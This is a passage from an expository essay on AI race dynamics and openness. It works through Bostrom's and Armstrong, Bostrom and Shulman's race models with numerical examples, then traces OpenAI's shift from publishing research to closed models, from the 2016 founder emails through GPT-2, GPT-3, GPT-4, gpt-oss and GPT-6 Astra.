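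A second problem arises if the safe version of an AI performs worse, for example by running a hundred times slower than the unsafe version. A developer with a large lead could accept that handicap long enough to reach an agreement that keeps unsafe systems from being launched, but a developer in a close race would lose by accepting it. More competitors make both problems worse, partly because larger groups find it harder to agree.

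Openness might also bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time for safety research. Safety researchers already shared most of their work, so further openness would speed up their work less than other AI work. Bostrom gave this effect little weight because he expected openness to change the arrival date only modestly. He thought it mattered much more that openness would make the race closer.

### What openness does to the risk of monopoly

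Openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. If algorithms are public, a monopoly would have to rest on hardware or data. Bostrom thought one company was less likely to corner the world's computing power than to make a decisive discovery in secret. Influence over the future would then roughly follow existing wealth and political power, which might appeal to someone who trusts governments and existing elites more than a lucky laboratory.

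The effect is different if ideas are scarce and hardware is plentiful. Suppose an AGI requires five new ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one while a large group has a 50 percent chance. If both work in secret, the group is 3,125 times as likely to find all five. If other people have published four of the ideas, the group is only five times as likely to find the fifth. Openness therefore improves the odds of small teams, and one that adds the last idea might gain a monopoly of its own.

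Bostrom also thought openness had the drawback of making a singleton, a world with a single top-level decision-maker, less likely. He feared that some future technology would make attack much easier than defense. If anyone could cheaply engineer an organism that ruins the natural environment, and protection against it remained prohibitively expensive, one of many independent powers would probably release it eventually. He thought coordinating against such a threat might be easier if only a few actors had advanced AI at the start.

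He also did not think openness was a reliable way to get AIs that restrain one another, since laboratories that share code may share its flaws too. If having several AIs did help, a single developer could create a balanced set itself.

His conclusion about monopoly depends on whose interests count. He thought the political effects of a closer race were, on balance, bad for reducing the risk of extinction. But the race could be in the interest of people alive today, because they might live to see advanced AI, and a small share of an immensely rich future could be worth almost as much to a person as a large one. His judgment about extinction is also less secure than his argument about time. It assumes that failure to coordinate is more dangerous than a singleton that serves a few, and his paper gives no way to estimate either danger.

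### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. A journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), appeared in *AI & Society*. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
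- Precautions slow a team down. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

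Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Only the two strongest matter, and Δ is the difference between their capabilities. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the runner-up has two options:

1. **Stay behind.** The leader succeeds with probability s, which the runner-up values at 1 − e. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e).
2. **Overtake.** To win, the runner-up must make up the difference in capability by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ.

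The runner-up stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to es ≤ Δ. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to Δ/e without provoking a challenge. More safety raises the leader's chance of success, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader's margin is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Staying behind and overtaking are then both worth 0.2 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, staying behind would be worth 0.25 and overtaking almost 0.3, so the runner-up would lower its own safety to win. If the leader publishes its code and its margin falls to 0.05, its safety level drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

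After publication, the leader in this example takes more risk because a careful team would lose to a less careful one, not because it has become more reckless. The percentages mean little, because nobody knows how to measure capability, safety and enmity on these scales. The useful result is that safety depends on the ratio of the margin to the enmity, so a smaller margin has the same effect as greater enmity.

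### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With n teams, the average gap between the two strongest is µ/(n + 1), so it is half as large with five teams as with two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging teams to merge. In 2015 OpenAI's founders did the opposite by adding a well-funded competitor.

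The finding about information was less expected. "Information" here means knowledge of how capable each team is. It does not include knowledge of how to build AI. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases, and their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
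| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability cannot tell when a small cut in safety would win the race, and in most cases the cut would only make its AI more dangerous. But two teams that know they are almost level can see that such a cut would decide the race. This is why Bostrom cited the model in a footnote as a reason for caution about publishing capabilities.

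The result has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability varies little, disaster is less likely if every team knows everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private. When capabilities are private and matter much more than corner-cutting, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners.

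The effect of disclosing capabilities also depends on whether the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a two-country version of the model, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. As luck disappears, their results approach the formula s = Δ/e. With more luck, cutting corners gains less, both sides take more precautions, and public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge. In one simulation, this switch happens at a moderate level of luck. They concluded that disclosure is dangerous mainly in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

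They illustrated the benefit of disclosure with the missile race of the 1950s. The U.S. Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their opposite case was the Space Race, in which the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were behind but close, and they sped up. Two cases cannot confirm a model, but they show why Bostrom's "mixed" verdict on publishing capabilities is more accurate than a simple warning against it.

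### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledged that their model was simple and did not allow enmity to vary between teams, teams to be uncertain about one another, or the race to unfold over time. Several of these omissions are directly relevant to openness.

**Shared safety work.** In the model, each team bears the full slowdown from its own precautions, and nothing it learns about safety helps the others. If someone publishes a technique that halves this slowdown, a team's score becomes c − s/2, and the same reasoning gives a safety level of 2Δ/e. With the original margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. Publishing the technique has the same effect as doubling the leader's margin, and it helps whichever team wins. This supports Bostrom's view that developers should share safety methods even if they keep their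 code secret.

**Detection.** No one in the model catches a team that skips its precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a race game in which a developer earns nothing if others discover that it ignored safety, because nobody then adopts its product. The greater the chance of discovery, the less a developer gains by ignoring safety. Hibbard's hope that others would notice a dangerous project depends on this mechanism, and open code or outside inspection could make discovery more likely.

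The model keeps enmity (e) fixed, but openness might lower it. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technologies or discoveries to build trust, though this also reduces the leader's margin. Under their formula, if publication cuts the margin from 0.2 to 0.05, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.125 to keep the safety level at 0.4. Publishing goals is a safer way to gain trust, because it reveals little about how to build the AI.

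Developers could also promise to share the rewards. Bostrom suggested that they own stock in one another, start joint ventures or pledge to collaborate, since a team that gains from a rival's success has less reason to rush. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes up the same idea and builds on the model's enmity term. A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to share extraordinary profits from AI, which can reduce enmity without giving anyone the code.

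**Accidents by the losers.** In the original model, only the winning team can cause a disaster. In reality, laboratories that end up losing a race also test powerful systems during it. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, both sides took fewer precautions in most cases, since each received only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

A larger lead may also not always be safer. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a model by Stafford and colleagues that follows a race over time, a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a simple race game on human players and found that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If real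 laboratories behave like this, helping a desperate competitor catch up could lead it to take fewer risks, although the leader would then have less room to be careful. An artificial game cannot show which effect would be stronger among companies.

### When rivals can respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so knowing a rival's progress can only help it decide whether to gamble. In a longer race, each side can also react to what the other does, which changes the value of information.

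*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, both firms racing is no longer a stable outcome. In between, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do.

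They then allowed the firms to hide new models for a while before releasing them. A firm that promises restraint can use this time to race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. Their formulas value permanent restraint at 0.400 times the firm's starting rate of profit, using profit and speed values from one of their examples and a constant risk of disaster. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices, so restraint holds only if the rival finds out soon enough.

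This is a stronger argument for openness about capabilities than Bostrom had in 2016. It does not require anyone to publish code, because an outside evaluator working inside each laboratory could report on unreleased models. But transparency makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. When firms could hide their models, joint racing remained a stable outcome however short the delay. The analysis also covers only two firms, and a third that ignored the agreement could make restraint pointless for the others.

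*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether a shared danger can restrain a race. In its model, players race for fear that a rival will move first, however large the catastrophe would be. Each player suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size does not affect the decision to move first. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion partly because, in their model, slowing down reduces the danger by letting safety research catch up. Whether fear of disaster restrains a race therefore depends on whether the leader can make the world safer by waiting or would only let someone else cause the same disaster.

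### Krakovna's division between strategy and technique

Krakovna turned this analysis into a practical proposal in August 2016. She distinguished strategic information about AI development, such as a developer's goals, forecasts, timelines and ethics board membership, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She accepted Bostrom's view that sharing strategic information is likely to be beneficial in both the short and long run, and that sharing technical information may eventually intensify the race.

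Within the technical category, she favored sharing papers and data but not everything needed to run an AGI. In the race model, publishing a paper narrows the leader's margin less than releasing working code does, so a laboratory could let scientists check its ideas and still keep some of its lead. She also thought full secrecy was impractical in 2016, because AI researchers had strong reasons to release at least some code, both to gain recognition and to let others replicate their results.

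How much of a lead this would save depends on the competitors. The laboratories most likely to be close behind are rich and have experienced engineers, so a paper may be nearly as useful to them as code. Withholding code is better at keeping powerful systems from small groups and amateurs, so the proposal is a stronger safeguard against misuse than against a race between the leading companies.

Krakovna wanted those companies to write joint guidelines on what to share, with different rules for the short and the long term. She conceded that outsiders would find it hard to check how much technical information a company was sharing, or to enforce either openness or secrecy, but she still saw little harm in guidelines. Guidelines that are hard to check or enforce are weakest, however, when competition is most intense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing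 is likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. A company under that pressure can easily stop publishing its plans and safety results along with its code, although only the code would help a rival catch up.

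## How OpenAI moved away from openness

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its founders were already agreeing in private that they would share less of their research as they got closer to building AI. The word "open" in the company's name could mean that OpenAI would publish its science, publish the weights of its models, or keep both to itself and let everyone benefit from the results. OpenAI has combined these in different ways for its main language models:

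| Model | Science | Weights | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Paper published, training data withheld | Published in four stages | Anyone |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Paper published | Withheld | At first, approved applicants |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results published, most details of its construction withheld | Withheld | Subscribers and business customers |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Architecture described, training data withheld | Published | Anyone with suitable hardware |

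### The email of January 2016

On January 2, 2016, an acquaintance whose name is redacted in the released copy wrote to Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to warn him about OpenAI. The acquaintance wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?". Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and the founders then discussed the essay.

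Sutskever replied within an hour. He summarized the essay as a warning about a hard takeoff in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He did not dispute this, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

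Sutskever accepted only part of Alexander's argument. Alexander had warned that somebody could scale up a weak early version before its makers finished checking it. Sutskever still planned to publish early work and stop later, but did not explain how OpenAI would know when.

He also gave a reason for openness unrelated to safety, adding in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Bostrom also noted that good researchers prefer employers that let them publish. A company that publishes partly to attract staff has less reason to continue once it is famous. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a blog post answering a lawsuit by Musk, the main text ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment.

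The founders acknowledged that openness was conditional. Brockman wrote in January 2016 that only OpenAI's mission was fixed and everything else was a tactic. He wrote that being "quite open" had the best impact at the time, but that he could imagine writing proprietary code for an important partner as a very rare exception. In March he drafted an answer for *Wired*'s fact checker, saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology but would always give away "all the benefits" of its research. Musk approved the draft.

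An attentive reader could therefore have known that the policy might change. But Altman had told Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, and few readers would have taken that to mean that only the benefits would be shared.

### The Charter of 2018

According to OpenAI, its founders realized in early 2017 that their plan would cost far more than they had expected, after they estimated that the computing power AGI might need would cost billions of dollars a year. An AI that OpenAI was building for the video game Dota also needed much more computing power than planned. In emails that OpenAI later published, Musk asked in June for the cheapest way to ensure that computing power was "not a constraint". Sutskever wrote in July that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI might cost less than $10 billion in hardware.

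OpenAI's public mission page, which allowed for secrecy on safety grounds, dates from about this time, when the company had 60 researchers and engineers. OpenAI also promised there that it would "not keep information private for private benefit". This promise rules out commercial secrecy, so outsiders can compare it with the company's later decisions.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research, but that it expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Both expectations are close to Bostrom's 2016 advice. The Charter defined the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which is much the same as what Sutskever had meant by "open" in his private email.

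OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would need "substantial resources", but it did not give money as a reason to publish less. The founders had known for about a year that they would need billions. They may not yet have seen that earning the money would require secrecy, or they may have preferred to give the reason that sounded better. Nothing in the released documents shows which is true.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month experiment

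OpenAI first applied the Charter's warning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and the model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the trained model, the training code and the data set because people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It published a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

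OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, so that it could study each before publishing the next:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It had "concerns about malicious applications" of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
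| November 5 | 1.5 billion | It had found no strong evidence of misuse |

Synced (2019) reported the final release the same day. OpenAI originally counted 117 and 345 million parameters in the two smallest models, so older articles give those numbers.

During the nine months, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models or to their output, partly under a legal agreement that limited them to non-commercial research. This was another kind of openness, which lets vetted outsiders test a model before everyone has it. The groups found reasons for concern. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for four extremist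 ideologies.

The Cornell group's later results made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI reported that readers rated the text of the 1.5-billion-parameter model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the next smaller one. Doubling the size had added little, so publishing the largest model would not make fake articles much more convincing.

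Detecting machine-written text was harder. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to use alone. OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. If 10,000 of a million articles were machine-written, a detector that was right 95 percent of the time on both machine and human text would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 human-written articles, so about five of every six flags would be wrong.

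Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by watching online forums where people organize disinformation and abuse, and reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They saw some talk of misusing the model, which they attributed to press coverage, but it had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Nobody appeared to be writing code or documentation for an attack. They warned that this method could not detect governments or skilled criminal groups, which do not plan on public forums.

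OpenAI's findings do not show that withholding the model prevented harm. If nobody misused the smaller versions, that could mean the full model would have been harmless from the start, or that the delay gave platforms and researchers time to prepare. OpenAI eventually published the weights, which is some evidence that it took the experiment seriously.

### What critics and defenders said about GPT-2

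Some AI researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that considering how people might misuse a model before releasing it was the only sustainable path for AI research.

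Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, considered whom OpenAI would stop by withholding GPT-2's weights. He estimated that training a similar model in a month would take 80 graphics processors and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay this, but a small organization that wanted to study the model or build defenses could not. Withholding the weights would hold back many defenders and few serious attackers. But it would also give society a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker before they publish a flaw. Howard thought releasing and withholding the weights both had bad results, and said he did not know which was better.

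His estimate of the timing was about right. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Two researchers at Brown University published a replica that month, partly to show that it could be done. GPT-2 was an early test of Krakovna's proposal to publish papers but withhold what people need to run a system. Withholding the weights delayed amateurs for some months but did little to slow well-funded laboratories.

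The experiment influenced other developers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released a language model in stages, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, kept some of its models private. A student in Munich who had planned to publish a replica of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to researchers. But such restraint works only if every developer takes part and nobody leaks a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered the model as a hosted service.

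### GPT-3 and the sale of access

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its leading language models. In 2019 it had set up a profit-making arm and accepted an investment from Microsoft. In a passage that TechTalks quotes, it said at the time that building a product would be the obvious way to pay for computing power but would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, but in June 2020 it launched a product.

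The product was an API, or application programming interface, which lets other companies' programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive its answer. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of open-sourcing them:

- **Money:** Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
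- **Cost to users:** Few organizations could afford to run such large models, so the API would give smaller businesses better access.
- **Control:** OpenAI could respond to misuse and cut off customers, which is impossible once anyone can download a model.

The point about cost to users was true in 2020. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, about eleven times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics processor. GPT-2's take up three gigabytes and fit on a home computer. This explains why OpenAI offered an API, but not why it withheld the weights. It could have published them as well, and customers who could not run the model would still have paid for the API. The organizations with enough hardware to run it were mostly large companies, some of which could have sold the same service more cheaply.

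Control is a better reason for withholding weights. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live and promised to end access for harassment, spam and similar uses. OpenAI (2024) later told a US government agency in a comment that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies. The example shows that OpenAI can police its own service, but it is weaker evidence that this policing prevents attacks, because the hackers could have switched to another developer's open model.

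In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and promised that API customers would keep their access. CNN (2020) described the license as exclusive and quoted Musk as saying it "does seem like the opposite of open". The license is hard to explain on safety grounds alone because Microsoft had funded OpenAI's research, though OpenAI can argue that one accountable partner is easier to supervise than thousands of downloaders.

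OpenAI still published some model weights after 2020, including those of CLIP, which relates images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it offered what it called its "flagship" models only through its API and commercial products such as ChatGPT.

### GPT-4 and the end of shared science

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights secret but described the model's design and training in a long paper. For GPT-4, it published many test results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) but withheld the model's size, other details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, the data set and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It said it planned to show further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these reasons against the scientific value of transparency.

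Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. He said safety was "not yet as salient" but would become so as models grew more powerful. He also rejected the company's earlier approach: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

Ilya Sutskever's 2023 apology is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, in which he recommended publishing for a while and then stopping. He could have said in 2023 that the plan was working. The two statements are consistent if he was apologizing for the public promise of open source and not for the private plan. In 2024 OpenAI returned to the position in the email, arguing that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI".

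Critics of the report said its secrecy also harmed safety. Ben Schmidt, of the software company Nomic AI, told The Verge that people need to know what went into a model to decide where they can rely on it. Hibbard had made the same argument for transparency. OpenAI did publish an account of its safety testing, including dangerous answers from early versions of GPT-4, so outsiders learned about some of the risks but could not trace them to the training data.

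OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's design cannot have been aimed at ordinary misuse, since a spammer needs a working model and has no use for its parameter count. Only those able to build a rival model can exploit such details. Alexander and Bostrom recommended keeping the details from them for safety, but companies also do this to protect their revenue. The two motives can be told apart only by what the company does with its lead. OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, which is how Bostrom hoped a leader would use its time. But the release also set off a burst of competition, and Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons for secrecy supports the commercial explanation.

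### The return of open weights in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models on many tests. Eleven days later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was not the highest priority. He also said that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

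OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish a language model's weights, then postponed the release twice. The second time, in July, Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests. On August 5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under a license that allows commercial use and modification. Before the release, it tested how far an attacker could push the larger model toward dangerous uses.

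OpenAI said the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models, and ran on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needed 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. OpenAI's 2020 argument that open models would be useless to smaller organizations no longer applied to models like these. It now cited those organizations as a reason to publish, along with its wish for people around the world to build on American models.

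The release changed OpenAI's policy but did not restore its 2015 approach. OpenAI did not publish the training data or the code it had used for training. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its new flagship, without publishing the weights. OpenAI had added open-weight models to a business based on closed ones, at a time when competitors had already released comparable open models.

That timing has both a safety and a commercial explanation. Once similar models are free to download, a new one adds little danger and earns little money. OpenAI had raised both considerations a year earlier in a comment to the US government. It listed the commercial advantages other companies gained from open weights, including a stronger brand, easier recruiting and help from outside developers in improving their technology, and it predicted that frontier capabilities would eventually spread widely whatever one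 developer did.

### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

Until 2026, OpenAI was still open in only one sense, that everyone could use its best models, if only as customers. In September 2026 it limited this access too. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access gradually.

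This decision is closest to what the founders described in 2016, when Brockman wrote that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. It also costs OpenAI sales, at least for a time, so commercial motives don't explain it well. Critics can object that a private company now decides which defenders get the strongest tools. Howard made a broader version of this complaint about GPT-2, but it is more serious for Astra because outsiders can't build a replacement for $100,000.

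OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's latest tax filing, published in November 2025, describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", while every earlier filing had included "safely". The change does not show that OpenAI does less safety work, and the Charter still speaks of "safe and beneficial AGI". But shared benefits are now the only promise in the statement, and the hardest to check. Anyone can verify whether a company has published a paper or model weights, but people disagree about whether a subscription service with a free version benefits everyone.

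### Safety, competition or cost

The three usual explanations for OpenAI's retreat from openness are hard to separate, because selling access to a closed model pays for computing, keeps rivals from copying the model and lets the developer cut off abusers. The explanations are easiest to test in cases where the different motives would have led to different decisions.

The **cost** of computing explains why OpenAI needed large revenues, which the founders discussed in emails before any model was secret. Cost alone does not explain the secrecy, since a company can charge for running a model whose weights are public. But publishing the weights would have let other companies sell the same service, so cost led to secrecy only because OpenAI had competitors.

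**Safety** is the explanation supported by the oldest documents. The founders planned a safety exception in 2015, Sutskever accepted Alexander's argument in 2016, and the Charter warned that OpenAI would publish less two years before it had a product. Critics who say that the company invented the safety argument to justify its profits are therefore wrong about the order of events. But all these documents were about dangerous technology or the approach of AGI, and OpenAI closed its models long before it thought them very dangerous. In its 2024 comment, it wrote that the difference between open weights and an API had "limited consequences" for safety at the time, because even its most capable models, which then included GPT-4, were not "especially risky". A defender can reply that publication is irreversible, so a developer has to decide before it has the evidence, and that it is wise to practice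 caution while mistakes do little harm. This is a good defense of a delay like GPT-2's, but a weaker one of withholding GPT-3's weights for years after the company had learned how people used the model.

Competition explains the decisions that are hardest to explain by safety. OpenAI gave both as reasons for keeping details of GPT-4 secret, and Sutskever said competition was the more important one. Competition also explains the timing of gpt-oss, which followed DeepSeek's success. It is the motive that conflicts most directly with OpenAI's promise not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI could answer that its revenue pays for a mission that benefits everyone, but that reasoning would justify almost any trade secret.

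The evidence therefore suggests that safety best explains GPT-2's staged release and the limits on Astra, the need for money best explains the sale of GPT-3, and competition best explains the secrecy about GPT-4. This evidence comes from what OpenAI and its founders chose to write down or had to reveal in court, and the internal discussions about GPT-3 and GPT-4 are mostly still private.

*OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, and PBS quoted his offer to drop the case if the company renamed itself "ClosedAI". Yet Musk had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. His complaint about Microsoft is stronger than his complaint about secrecy, because he did not agree at that point to an exclusive license for one large company. Researchers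 who joined OpenAI because it published, and members of the public who believed Altman's promise in 2015, have a better case than Musk, since nobody had shown them the email.

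## From many AIs to one trusted laboratory

In 2015 Altman promised openness, and he also expected "many, many AIs" to stop a bad one. That would have made it less important to trust any single laboratory, including OpenAI. Within two years OpenAI's founders were planning to lead the field and arguing over who should control the laboratory.

### Why OpenAI wanted the lead

The founders changed their plans partly because of what they learned about computing. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk, in one of the emails OpenAI published, that a university group had once been able to compete with Google because a large cluster of machines let a laboratory run more experiments, but not bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. If he was right, publishing ideas would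 not produce many comparable AIs, because few organizations could afford to build them.

A month later Sutskever listed what OpenAI had to do: have the best AI results every year, expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. Eighteen months earlier he had worried that an unscrupulous developer might have an overwhelming amount of hardware, but now he wanted that advantage for OpenAI. His plan was safe only if OpenAI used its lead well, so the laboratory's governance became much more important.

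### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders were already discussing a for-profit company that could raise the money. In September 2017 Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. With 16 members, he would have a quarter of the votes.

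His own rules gave the others reason to doubt this. Adding a director required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an addition. Musk's four appointees could have preserved his majority indefinitely by keeping the board at seven.

Brockman and Sutskever objected on September 20. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and concluded that building a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to would be a bad idea. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI and that Brockman and Sutskever's greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual.

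Brockman and Sutskever recognized that their own laboratory could become the ruling elite Hibbard had warned about. Hibbard had asked for public oversight, but they looked for the remedy in the company's structure and leaders. They no longer relied on a balance between many AIs, but on one between Altman and Musk, and they had doubts about both men. They called Altman a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk and admitted that they were much worse at it themselves. In the same email, they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

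Musk ended the talks that day and resigned as co-chair five months later. Brockman's private notes, disclosed in the lawsuit, show that he was also thinking about money. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, he asked himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after assuring Musk that he wanted to continue as a non-profit, he wrote that if the founders were running a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie".

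Musk's proposal allowed one-man control whatever Brockman's motives were, so the notes do not refute the argument about Musk. But they weaken the case for relying on the founders to restrain one another. The September email had already conceded that the prospect of financial return led its two writers to neglect the question of control.

### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

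OpenAI publicly committed to the first idea in its Charter that April. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

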